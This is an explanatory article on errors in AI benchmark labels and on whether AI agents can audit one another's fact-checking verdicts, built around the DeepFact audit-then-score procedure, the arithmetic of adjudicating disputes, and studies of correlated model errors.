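# Can AI agents audit other agents' answers, and does adjudication consolidate a benchmark or expand it?

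## Why would a benchmark need an auditor?

A benchmark is a set of test items that researchers use to score AI systems. Every item has a label, which is the verdict that counts as correct, and some benchmarks also keep a rationale, the written evidence behind the label. A system's score is the share of items on which its answer matches the label. Most of the figures that companies and researchers quote when they compare AI models are scores of this kind.

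A benchmark only works if its labels are right, and on hard material a good many of them are wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 very difficult questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had outside experts check the wording, answer and rationale of the questions, and compared the reference answers with repeated attempts by several models. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and set the remaining 689 aside as uncertain. On questions with a faulty problem statement or answer, the same models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on average after the repairs.

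FrontierMath, a collection of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, has a similar history. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. OpenAI found similar faults in two programming benchmarks. It stopped using SWE-bench Verified after auditing a subset of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and retracts the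 recommendation.

Machine-learning researchers often call a benchmark's labels its "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, object to the phrase because labels depend on decisions about whom to ask, what to record and which categories to allow, and other decisions would have produced other labels. This is true of every benchmark above. But some labels are also wrong by the benchmark's own rules, and those are the ones someone could find and fix.

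### Is this sentence supported?

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes finding and fixing errors part of the benchmark itself. It works with deep research reports, which are long documents that AI agents write to answer research questions. (An agent here is a language model that works in several steps with tools such as web search.) A report can contain hundreds of factual claims, many of which combine information from several papers.

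A verifier is an agent that decides whether the scientific literature supports a given sentence from a report. It receives the full report along with the sentence, because a sentence like "the study found a similar effect" can't be understood on its own, and it returns a verdict and a rationale. The verifier has to search beyond any paper the sentence cites, because many sentences have no citation and a cited paper may be outdated or disputed.

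Huang and colleagues use three labels:

- **Supported:** sources cover every factual element of the sentence, and no equally credible source contradicts any of them.
- **Contradictory:** a reliable source refutes at least one element, and no equally strong evidence backs it.
- **Inconclusive:** nothing refutes the sentence, but at least one element lacks adequate support.

The standard is strict because a sentence is judged by its weakest element. One report stated that the designers of a research agent had tested it on several "multi-hop" question sets, whose questions require combining several facts. The list of sets was accurate and a verifier passed the sentence, but the human expert marked it contradictory because one of the sets, Natural Questions, generally counts as single-hop. The scheme does not cover opinions, plans or section headings.

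When scoring verifiers, the DeepFact researchers merge inconclusive and contradictory into a single label, unsupported. Such decisions can change scores a lot, and this is the kind that Högberg and her co-authors have in mind. They describe a project that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. After the investigators regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types, a newly trained classifier reached 92%. The merge in DeepFact also means that a label can change from inconclusive to contradictory without affecting any verifier's score.

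### How often unaided experts were right

The usual way to get labels for a task like this is to ask experts once and treat their answers as correct. Huang and colleagues tested how well that works. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in their area. Each expert wrote six research questions in that area. Three deep-research systems wrote reports on the questions, and the expert chose the report from each system that they felt most confident verifying.

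Each report contains hundreds of claims, and a single hard one may take hours to check, so the researchers sampled 40 from each report. They favoured claims that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. The experts earned about $30 an hour on average and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

The hidden tests, which the paper calls "micro-gold", were claims whose correct verdict the researchers already knew. They were mixed in with the rest and made up 25% of the items. There were two ways to make them.

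To create an unsupported claim, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and planted an error in it. They used kinds of error that deep-research systems had made in a pilot study: misattributed sources, distorted numbers, causes swapped with effects, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. This takes little work, because the researcher only has to confirm that the edit made the sentence wrong, not search the literature for everything the sentence might imply.

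For supported claims, they picked sentences with an explicit citation and a narrow scope, such as a specific statistic. A language model checked that the cited source entailed each sentence, then a person checked both the entailment and the scope. They planned to have four unsupported claims for every supported one.

One planted error from the paper's appendix shows how subtle the edits can be. A report on language learning described a study of 245 users of the app Duolingo. The original sentence said that "grit" (perseverance in learning a second language) was among the factors associated with better listening scores, and that motivation and age also played roles. The altered sentence said that grit was the primary factor that determined listening scores, with little influence from motivation or age. The study, the participants and the direction of the effect are unchanged. A reader who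 knows the field could easily accept the altered sentence, and only someone who opens the study and looks for the qualifiers will catch the error.

The unaided experts scored 60.8% on the known-answer claims, although they had reported high confidence in their verdicts. The benchmark's test portion contains 143 such claims, so 60.8% corresponds to 87 right and 56 wrong.

The experts' score mostly measures how often a specialist catches a subtle planted error, because 120 of the 143 claims contain one. An annotator who marked every claim unsupported without reading it would have scored 84%, though the experts did not know the mix and had no reason to try this. The experts still missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, more than a quarter, even if all 23 of the other claims were among their 56 mistakes.

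The 60.8% figure is not an estimate of how many ordinary labels in the benchmark were correct. Without the planted errors, only 27% of the test claims are unsupported, and an expert whose main weakness is letting errors through would do better on that mix than on the hidden tests. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a plain-language account of the project, describes the figure as accuracy "on benchmarks", which is looser than the study supports. The sample of experts is also small. The test set has 15 reports and each expert took three, which implies five experts.

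The known answers look sound. About a month after the annotation, the researchers showed the experts how they had constructed each hidden claim and asked whether they agreed with the intended verdict. The experts agreed on all but one (99.3%). Because they had been shown the planted errors, their agreement is a check on how the claims were constructed, but it is little evidence of how hard the claims were to judge without seeing the errors.

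Based on their pilot, Huang and colleagues doubt that hiring more experts per claim and taking a vote would help much. Expertise at this level is so narrow that a specialist in one branch of language-model research became slower and less accurate on a neighbouring branch. Second annotators also tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without raising accuracy. The pilot was not a measured comparison, so a well-funded panel of close specialists might still beat 60.8% comfortably, though it would be hard to assemble one for every report.

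### Disagreement as a clue

If labels are this fallible, a mismatch between a verifier and a label may be the first sign that the label is wrong, though ordinary scoring counts it against the verifier. One might hope to tell which is wrong from the number of systems that disagree with the label.

Two recent checks of multiple-choice benchmarks show how well that works. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports work by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a long-standing test of academic knowledge. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the answer key gave another. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. Unanimous disagreement with the key was therefore a very reliable sign of an error, but it missed most of the known ones, since the models unanimously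 opposed only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that an earlier expert review had corrected.

A looser rule flags many questions whose official answers are correct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged a question when at least half the models agreed on an answer other than the official one. A verifier with access to authoritative security sources examined roughly 1,000 flagged questions. It judged only the official answer wrong in 23.8% of them and the official answer right in 65.4%. In the rest, it was uncertain or judged both answers wrong. Adopting the models' answer on every flagged question would therefore have replaced far more correct labels than incorrect ones.

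Majority voting either leaves most of the errors in place or introduces new ones. An auditor, who can be a person or an agent, has to look at the evidence on each side of a dispute and decide. This process is called adjudication.

### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues call their procedure audit-then-score. It starts from a seed benchmark with labels from human experts, and each round runs as follows.

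1. A verifier checks every claim in the current version of the benchmark and returns a verdict and a rationale for each. In this role it is the challenger.
2. Wherever its verdict differs from the label, the challenger submits a proposal consisting of the new verdict and the evidence for it.
3. The auditor sets the proposed rationale beside the existing one. If the new evidence is stronger or more coherent, the auditor accepts the proposal, and otherwise rejects it.
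4. The accepted proposals overwrite the old labels and rationales, which produces the next version of the benchmark.
5. The researchers score all of the challenger's verdicts against the new version.

In symbols, let Bₜ be version *t* of the benchmark. Its entry for claim *i* contains the claim cᵢ, the report dᵢ it came from, the label yᵢ and the rationale ρᵢ. The challenger returns a verdict ŷᵢ and a rationale ρ̂ᵢ. Then

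ΔBₜ = { (cᵢ, dᵢ, ŷᵢ, ρ̂ᵢ) : ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ and A(ρ̂ᵢ, ρᵢ) = accept }

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ ⊕ ΔBₜ

Here A is the auditor's decision and ⊕ means "overwrite the matching entries". The challenger's verdict and rationale replace the current ones on every claim where the two verdicts differed and the auditor preferred the challenger's evidence. All other entries carry over unchanged to the next version. The challenger's score is the share of claims on which ŷᵢ equals the label in Bₜ₊₁.

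Suppose a report on city heat contains the sentence "A trial in three cities found that white roofs cut household electricity use by a fifth." An expert finds a press summary that mentions a fall of a fifth and labels the claim "supported". The seed benchmark records that label, with the press summary as its rationale.

A challenger runs on the benchmark and retrieves the full trial report. It finds that the one-fifth drop applied only to air-conditioning electricity, while total household use fell by 4%. Its verdict, "contradictory", differs from the label, so it submits a proposal with both figures and their location in the report. The auditor compares a press summary with the trial's own results and accepts the proposal. In the next version of the benchmark, the label is "contradictory" and the rationale cites the trial report. The challenger gets credit for its correct verdict, which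 ordinary scoring would have marked wrong.

In the next round, a different verifier finds the same press summary and answers "supported." Because this answer conflicts with the new label, it also goes to the auditor, but this time the evidence on file is stronger. The auditor rejects the proposal and keeps the label, so the second verifier loses the point. It would have earned that point on the seed version, which is why Huang and colleagues want the benchmark version reported with every published score.

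If the first challenger had also stopped at the press summary, it would have returned "supported", in agreement with the label, and the auditor would have had no proposal to read. The wrong label would have survived the round, and the challenger would have earned credit for matching it. Audit-then-score examines only disagreements, so it can't catch an error that the label and the challenger share.

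The formula also gives the auditor only two rationales and has it choose between them. In the white-roof case, the auditor could prefer the trial's figures because a challenger had retrieved them. Human auditors in the study had somewhat more latitude, since they could revise a verdict as well as accept or reject it, and an expert brings knowledge that neither rationale contains.

The experts who had scored 60.8% on their own were the first auditors, and Huang and colleagues report that their accuracy on the known-answer claims reached 90.9% after three rounds of auditing. The researchers then gave the job to agents, which raises two questions. The first is who can be the auditor, and whether an agent that makes mistakes as a verifier can still adjudicate well. The second is whether an auditor only consolidates a benchmark or can also expand it. Consolidating a benchmark means making the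 best verdicts from evidence that existing outputs already contain. Expanding it means adding evidence or correct verdicts that no earlier output contained.

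## What happened when agents audited each other?

Expert auditing is expensive. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of annotators' time to build their benchmark. Disputes became less frequent as the labels improved, but the experts still had to work on 361 of the 621 test claims in the first round of auditing, 247 in the second and 182 in the third. If agents could adjudicate as well as the experts did, most of that later work would cost very little. To test this, the researchers repeated the exercise with agents in both roles and measured the results on the known-answer claims.

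### Three agents, six pairings

They used the three agents that had challenged the experts' labels, one in each of the human rounds:

- **A1** is SmolAgents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. SmolAgents is an open-source library for building agents. In this set-up, a main agent can send a second agent to search websites and collect evidence before it answers.
- **A2** is DeepFact-Eval, the verifier that Huang and colleagues built themselves, also running on GPT-4.1. It searches the literature more thoroughly than A1 does.
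- **A3** is DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5, a stronger model.

A1 and A2 use the same model but search differently, while A2 and A3 search the same way but use different models. A1 and A3 differ in both. A1 is clearly the weakest. It agreed with 68.8% of the labels across the whole test portion of the finished benchmark, compared with 83.4% for A2 and 87.2% for A3.

In the first round, each agent worked alone and returned a verdict and a rationale for every claim. An agent's solo accuracy is the share of known-answer claims it got right in this round. In the second round, each agent audited each of the other two, for six pairings in total. The auditor compared its own first-round output with the other agent's and gave a final verdict. Its own answers served as the existing benchmark and the other agent was the challenger, much as the experts had audited challenges to labels they had written.

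In one planted error, the researchers swapped two citations in a report on antibiotic resistance in soil and changed nothing else. The original report credited a 2025 paper with a finding about mobile pieces of DNA that help spread resistance genes, and a 2012 paper with the finding that resistance genes native to soil bacteria are less mobile but can persist for decades.

Suppose A1 confirms that both findings exist in the literature and answers "supported", while A3 opens the two papers, notices that the credits are reversed and answers "unsupported". As the auditor, A1 would have to recognise that A3's rationale is better than its own, whereas A3 would only have to keep its original answer.

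Huang and colleagues describe the auditor as adjudicating between the two first-round outputs, but do not say whether it could also run new searches at that stage. If it could, some of the improvement may have come from extra research rather than adjudication.

### Better than whom?

The researchers found that in all six pairings, the audited verdicts were more accurate than the audited agent had been on its own, so they call agents "non-regressive" auditors. They also found that it made little difference which agent did the auditing. A1 auditing A3 scored about the same as A3 auditing A1, which they take as a sign that auditors are limited more by the available evidence than by their skill at judging.

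The paper shows the accuracies behind these findings as bars in a chart and doesn't give their values in the text. One of the solo accuracies can be worked out from a table on the human rounds, which sorts the known-answer claims by whether the expert was right at first, whether the agent was right, and whether the expert was right after the audit. The experts in that table go from 60.8% to 80.4%, which matches their first round of auditing, so the agent must be A1. The rows in which the agent was right add up to 104 of the 143 claims, or 72.7%.

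It is easy to read too much into the first finding, because an auditor can beat the agent it audits without using any of that agent's work. If A3 audits A1 and ignores everything A1 wrote, the result is A3's solo accuracy, which is higher than A1's. An auditor can also beat its own solo accuracy trivially, as A1 would if it audited A3 and copied every answer. To beat the better of the two agents, an auditor has to take correct answers from both.

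In their first round, the experts' audit of A1 produced more accurate verdicts than either had reached before it. The experts had scored 60.8% alone and A1 had scored 72.7%. After they audited A1, their verdicts were 80.4% accurate, with 11 more correct claims than A1 had and 28 more than the experts had alone.

The only pair of agents that Huang and colleagues name as beating both members' solo accuracies is A2 and A3, whichever did the auditing. But their first finding implies that A1's audits of A2 and A3 also beat both members' solo accuracies. A1 was the weakest agent, so any result that beat the agent it audited also beat A1 alone.

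| Auditor | Audited agent | Beat the audited agent? | Beat the auditor alone? | Beat the better of the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication |
| A1 | A3 | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication |
| A2 | A1 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| A2 | A3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A3 | A1 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| A3 | A2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

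The two uncertain cases are those in which a stronger agent audited A1. A3 probably did at least as well auditing A1 as it had alone, because the result was "about the same" as when A1 audited A3, which beat A3's solo accuracy. But the two results may not have been identical, so a small loss is possible. For A2 auditing A1, the text doesn't compare the result with A2's solo accuracy. These cases matter to anyone who already has a good verifier and is deciding whether to have it audit a mediocre one.

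### How much can 143 claims show?

The test is small. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error, applied to an accuracy of 85% on 143 claims, gives

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 143) ≈ 0.059

or about 6 percentage points either way. The paper does not give this figure, and it is probably too low, because claims from the same report tend to be hard or easy together and the test set has only 15 reports.

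Comparing two results on the same claims is more precise than this, since only the claims on which the results differ can affect the comparison. Even so, a gain of three points is only about four claims. If an audit corrected four of an agent's answers and spoiled none, the gain could easily be luck, since four tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side one time in eight.

Huang and colleagues did run significance tests elsewhere in the paper. They drew 15 reports at random from the original 15, allowing repeats, and recalculated each difference, repeating this 20,000 times. The experts improved by 4.9 points between the second and third rounds of auditing, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 7.9. So a gain of about five points can be statistically significant on this test set if it is consistent across reports. But the paper reports these tests only for the experts' improvement and DeepFact-Eval's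 lead over other verifiers, not for the agents' audits.

All six pairings moved in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. But they are far from independent, since they reuse three sets of answers to the same claims, and a stronger agent could beat A1 without any skill at adjudication. The second finding is weaker still, because with so few claims, a real difference of several points between A1 auditing A3 and A3 auditing A1 could look like a tie.

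### The trouble with mostly planted errors

An accuracy in the mid-80s is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the claims are unsupported and answering "unsupported" every time would score 84%. A1's solo accuracy is 11 points below that. The experts were also below it after their first round of auditing, and only slightly above it, at about 86%, after their second.

The same imbalance could make a bad auditor look good. Scoring uses only two labels, so in any disagreement that affects the score, one agent answers "supported" and the other "unsupported". An auditor could then pick "unsupported" every time without reading either rationale. The table below gives invented results for two agents, X and Y, and for this auditor. The last column applies the same success rates to a set in which 27% of claims are unsupported, the share in DeepFact's test set without the planted errors.

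| | Planted errors caught (of 120) | Sound claims passed (of 23) | Accuracy on the 143 claims | Accuracy with 27% unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 100 | 20 | 84% | 86% |
| Y alone | 90 | 19 | 76% | 81% |
| Auditor that always picks "unsupported" | 112 | 17 | 90% | 79% |

On the known-answer claims, the careless auditor comfortably beats both agents, and its score is the same whether X or Y does the auditing. It would therefore reproduce both of DeepFact's findings without weighing any evidence. On the more ordinary mix of claims, it does worse than either agent because it rejects too many sound claims.

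There is no sign that the DeepFact agents behaved like this, and a milder bias towards "unsupported" would have a smaller effect. Separate accuracies for planted errors and sound claims would show how much of the improvement came from such a bias. The chart gives only overall accuracy, so the agents' success on the hidden tests may not extend to the rest of the benchmark.

### Auditors with a stake in the answer

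Every agent in the experiment audited a dispute it was part of. It had already chosen one of the two answers and written the case for it, which could make it less likely to switch to the other. The experts had the same conflict of interest. To limit this, the researchers did not tell them how good each agent was, and warned them that both the agents' answers and their own contained mistakes.

Huang and colleagues did not test a neutral auditor, though they could have, for instance by asking A2 to decide between A1 and A3. A neutral auditor would have no earlier answer to defend, but it also would not have researched the claim, so it isn't obvious whether it would do better than an agent involved in the dispute.

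The paper includes one small test of an agent as a second auditor. In a stricter version of the human rounds, the researchers changed a label only if both a human auditor and an agent auditor approved. With this rule, accuracy was 88% instead of 86% after the second round of auditing, and 90.2% instead of 90.9% after the third. Those differences are roughly three claims and one claim, too few to tell whether giving an agent a veto helps.

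The agents also had only one round of auditing, against a single opponent each time, whereas the experts had three rounds against progressively stronger challengers and kept returning to the same claims. One round is not enough to tell whether repeated audits by agents would keep improving a benchmark, or whether an error that one agent accepted would survive because later agents also found its rationale convincing.

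Amazon Science's account of the project presents auditing as a new role for human experts and doesn't mention the agent experiment. In the paper, however, Huang and colleagues plan to update the benchmark mainly with agent auditors, and bring experts back for periodic checks, until the benchmark's accuracy on the known-answer claims reaches 100%.

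## When can choosing between two answers beat both?

An auditor that can only choose between two answers will miss the 100% target set by Huang and colleagues if there is even one claim that both agents got wrong, however good its judgement is. Simple arithmetic shows the highest accuracy the auditor can reach and how good it has to be to beat the better of the two agents. The results from the six pairings of agents only partly answered the second question.

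### The arithmetic of a dispute

Suppose two agents judge the same claims, and every verdict is either "supported" or "unsupported". Each claim then falls into one of four groups. The letters stand for the share of claims in each group:

- *b*: both agents are right
- *p*: only the first agent is right
- *q*: only the second agent is right
- *w*: both agents are wrong

The first agent's solo accuracy is *b* + *p*, and the second's is *b* + *q*. With only two possible verdicts, exactly one agent is right whenever they disagree, so the share of claims they disagree on is *p* + *q*.

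Let *r* be the share of disputes that the auditor decides correctly. The auditor changes nothing where the agents agree, so

accuracy after adjudication = *b* + *r*(*p* + *q*)

A perfect auditor has *r* = 1 and reaches *b* + *p* + *q* = 1 − *w*. This is the pair ceiling, the share of claims that at least one of the two agents got right.

Now suppose the second agent is the better one. The audit beats it when *b* + *r*(*p* + *q*) is greater than *b* + *q*, which simplifies to

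*r* > *q* / (*p* + *q*)

The right-hand side is the better agent's share of the wins in disputed claims. If the agents are equally accurate, it is one half, and any auditor that does better than a coin toss will improve on both. If the better agent is right in nine disputes out of ten, the auditor has to decide more than 90% of them correctly to improve on that agent. Siding with the better agent every time would get exactly 90%, the same as using that agent alone.

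This is why a mediocre partner is hard to use. Take an invented pair in which the stronger agent scores 85%, the weaker one scores 70%, and both are wrong on 8% of claims. Only the weaker agent is right on 7% of claims and only the stronger on 22%, so the auditor must decide more than about 76% of disputes correctly to beat the stronger agent alone. If the partner scores 84% instead and the shared errors stay at 8%, the best possible score is still 92%, but the auditor's threshold falls to about 53%. The better partner helps by giving the auditor fewer chances to reject a correct answer from the stronger agent, even though it still corrects that agent on no more than 7% of claims.

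### Counting the experts' audit of A1

In DeepFact, these groups can be worked out only for the experts' audit of A1, the weakest agent. The paper reports the results as percentages of the known-answer claims, and the counts in the last column below are derived from those percentages. Each count is the only whole number out of 143 that rounds to the published percentage, and the counts add up to 143.

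| Expert alone | A1 | Expert after the audit | Published share | Claims (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

Before the audit, the experts were right on 87 claims and A1 was right on 104. They disagreed on 63 claims, with A1 right on 40 and the experts right on 23. To beat A1, the experts had to decide more than 40 of these 63 disputes (63.5%) correctly. They decided 51 (81%) correctly. Adding the 64 claims on which both were already right gives 115 correct claims, or 80.4% of all claims. Deciding every dispute correctly would have given 127, or 88.8%.

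The experts did about equally well whether A1 was right or wrong. They accepted its verdict in 32 of the 40 disputes where it was correct and kept their own in 19 of the 23 where it was wrong. An expert who always deferred to A1 would have decided all 40 of the former correctly but none of the other 23.

The gain over the experts' own first answers is very unlikely to be luck, because the audit corrected 32 of their verdicts and made only 4 correct ones wrong. The gain over A1 is less certain. On 27 claims, either the audited verdict or A1's was right but not both, and the audited verdict was the right one on 19 of them. If each of those claims had been a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty.

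The 81% needs the same caution as the agents' results, because with so many planted errors, a bias towards "unsupported" could produce a figure that high without any weighing of evidence.

Another experiment in the paper provides a check on the formula. Huang and colleagues replayed the audit with only a random portion of the disputes decided, leaving the expert's label in place for the rest. The formula predicts that accuracy will rise in a straight line from 60.8% with no auditing to 80.4% with full auditing, reaching 65.7% when the experts decide a quarter of the disputes, 70.6% for half and 75.5% for three quarters. The replay gave 66.4%, 72.0% and 73.4%, each within three claims of the prediction.

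### Errors that nobody disputes

The audit corrected none of the 16 claims that the experts and A1 both got wrong, because the auditor receives only disagreements. Each claim has only two possible verdicts, so two wrong answers always match, and agreement alone can't distinguish them from two correct answers.

The experts and A1 agreed on 80 claims and were wrong on one in five of them. Agreement between a specialist and an agent was therefore fairly weak evidence that a label was correct, at least on claims designed to mislead. Stronger challengers later exposed some of these errors by disputing them, and accuracy passed the 88.8% ceiling.

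The best score an auditor can reach by choosing between two answers depends on how many errors they share, as well as on how many each contains. The experts got 56 claims wrong and A1 got 39 wrong. If the experts had also made all 39 of A1's errors, a perfect auditor would have got 104 claims right, no more than A1 alone. If the errors had not overlapped at all, a perfect auditor would have reached 100%.

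If the experts and A1 had made their mistakes independently, we would expect both to be wrong on about 15 claims (56 × 39 / 143). Both were wrong on 16, so their mistakes were almost independent, which is about the best one can hope for from a pair. A person reading papers and a language model running searches probably go wrong for different reasons. Two agents may go wrong for more similar reasons, especially if they run on the same language model, as A1 and A2 do.

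### How often do models make the same mistake?

Models share mistakes much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

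These figures show the share of joint failures that an auditor would never see. On the four-option questions, the models would give the same wrong answer in 60% of these failures. The other 40% would reach the auditor as disputes in which neither answer is right. The figures don't give the pair ceiling, which depends on how often both models are wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. But accurate models also shared more of their mistakes with each other, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. Replacing both agents with better ones therefore reduces the number of errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors is likely to go undisputed. The researchers also used one model's answers as the answer key for others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a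 mistake that both models made counted as correct.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions without web access. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though questions that only one or two models missed would raise that average. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

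Manrique and colleagues tested a majority vote, which gave a model that scored 58% the same weight as one that scored 90%, and they did not have an auditor read the models' justifications. They conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers but that no unsupervised way of combining them recovers this knowledge, which is a broader conclusion than their experiment supports.

The 98.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because random guessing could match it. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of the questions. Even with only two agents and two possible verdicts, random guessing gives a ceiling of 75%. The ceiling rises as more answers are added, including bad ones, so a high ceiling is only useful if the auditor can tell which answer is correct.

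One response is to pair models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to identify such pairs in advance. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts many times, then measured how well a file-compression program compressed two models' answers together. Answers that compress well together share patterns. They then ran the same models on ten benchmarks and counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, correcting for each model's error rate and for wrong answers that are common across models.

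On the corrected scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose texts had the most in common averaged 0.167, while those with the least in common averaged 0.086. Similarity in meaning did not predict agreement, since the score was about 0.14 both for the pairs closest in meaning and for those furthest apart. Two models can evidently give different-sounding answers to open-ended prompts and still choose the same wrong option in a test.

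The relationship is modest. After Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.22, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. The study tested models without tools. Agents that search the web could share fewer errors because they find different documents, or more because the same misleading page comes up first for both. The text of DeepFact doesn't report how much its agents' errors overlap, so their pair ceilings are unknown.

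### Reading the answers instead of counting them

The usual way to combine several agents' answers to the same question is a majority vote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, replaced the vote with an auditor called AgentAuditor, which looks for where the agents' reasoning diverged.

AgentAuditor first splits each agent's written reasoning into single steps. It converts every step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the embeddings to merge the solutions into a tree. Two solutions share a branch until their next steps differ too much in meaning, and the tree forks there.

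At each fork whose outcome matters, a language model reads the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch. It checks the facts and calculations, the logic, and whether the steps meet the question's conditions, then picks a branch. If these checks don't settle the choice, it can keep several branches open and compare the complete solutions at the end.

In one of the paper's examples, a school mathematics problem, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, and the question is how many pizzas to buy. One agent adds six and four to get ten slices per friend, then can't work out the number of pizzas because the two kinds have different numbers of slices. A second agent counts a seventh person who isn't eating. The third keeps the two kinds separate and correctly gets three pizzas of each. An auditor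 that sees the first agent's addition next to the third agent's separate totals can spot the mistake without solving the whole problem.

Most of the experiments use mathematics and general-knowledge tests, but two use questions closer to fact-checking. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several passages, and TriviaQA questions test broad factual knowledge. Three agents answered each question, and every method below used the same three answers. The ceilings are derived from the share of the vote's errors where no agent had the right answer.

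| | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Language model that compares the three full solutions | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| AgentAuditor, prompted only | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2% | 63.4% |
| Ceiling (derived) | 41.7% | 69.4% |

The trained version was trained on forks where one branch led to the right answer. It closed 37% of the gap between voting and the ceiling on both question sets. Plain comparison of full solutions did no better than voting on MuSiQue and slightly worse on TriviaQA, so having a model choose the answer isn't enough to beat voting.

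All of the improvement came from contested questions, where the agents gave different answers. On these, the trained auditor raised accuracy from 24.6% to 31.9% on MuSiQue and from 44.0% to 50.7% on TriviaQA. Accuracy is low because, for many contested questions, none of the three answers is right. When at least one was right, the auditor chose correctly about 72% of the time on MuSiQue and 81% on TriviaQA, compared with 55% and 71% for the vote (these percentages are also derived). The TriviaQA figure matches the 81% that DeepFact's experts achieved, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

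When all three agents gave the same answer, the methods had no competing answers to choose between. This happened on 40% of the MuSiQue questions, and the shared answer was right only 37.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for unanimous answers on TriviaQA. The scoring requires an answer to match an accepted wording, so some answers marked wrong may be correct, but unanimity was still a poor guide to correctness on MuSiQue, the harder set.

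For most of the vote's mistakes, no auditor could have chosen the right answer because none of the three agents had produced it. This was true of 83.1% of the mistakes on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA.

The agents in these experiments were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the benefit may be smaller for stronger ones. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, AgentAuditor beat the vote by 3.3 to 4.1 points when the agents ran on the weakest model. When they ran on the strongest, the vote already scored 92% to 94%, and AgentAuditor added only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

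*Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a related system, SIGMA, with much stronger GPT-5.4 models. SIGMA groups answers by whether their reasoning agrees, has representatives of two groups challenge each other, and asks an adjudicator to decide without telling it how large the groups are. It scored 93.1% on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, compared with 89.9% for a vote over repeated answers. But SIGMA also selects which models answer each question, so adjudication may account for only part of the difference. When all the answers agree, SIGMA returns the shared answer without checking it.

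### If the auditor can look for itself

The pair ceiling assumes the auditor must pick one of the two answers. When a dispute has only two possible verdicts, letting the auditor reject both answers makes no difference, because one of the answers must be right. The auditor could still reject both rationales and write a better one, which would improve the benchmark's evidence but not its accuracy.

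The option to reject both answers matters more when there are many possible answers, because two different answers can both be wrong. Researchers who combine the results of medical trials often have two people independently extract the figures from each trial report and then settle any differences. Two language models could do the same job. Suppose 198 patients completed a trial, but one model records 212 and the other 240. The auditor can see that the figures differ, but can't get the right one by choosing between them. An auditor that can open the report can reject both and enter 198.

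Two models are less likely to agree by accident on a wrong number than on a wrong verdict of "supported", so agreement is better evidence when the answer is a number. Agreement is still unreliable when both models copy the same misleading figure, such as the number of patients who enrolled. A cross-check that looks only at mismatches would miss that figure, even if the auditor had the report.

Letting agents revise their answers can also produce answers outside the original set. In SIGMA, an agent can change its answer after a challenge. He et al. found that this corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong, so the adjudicator still has to decide whether to trust a revision.

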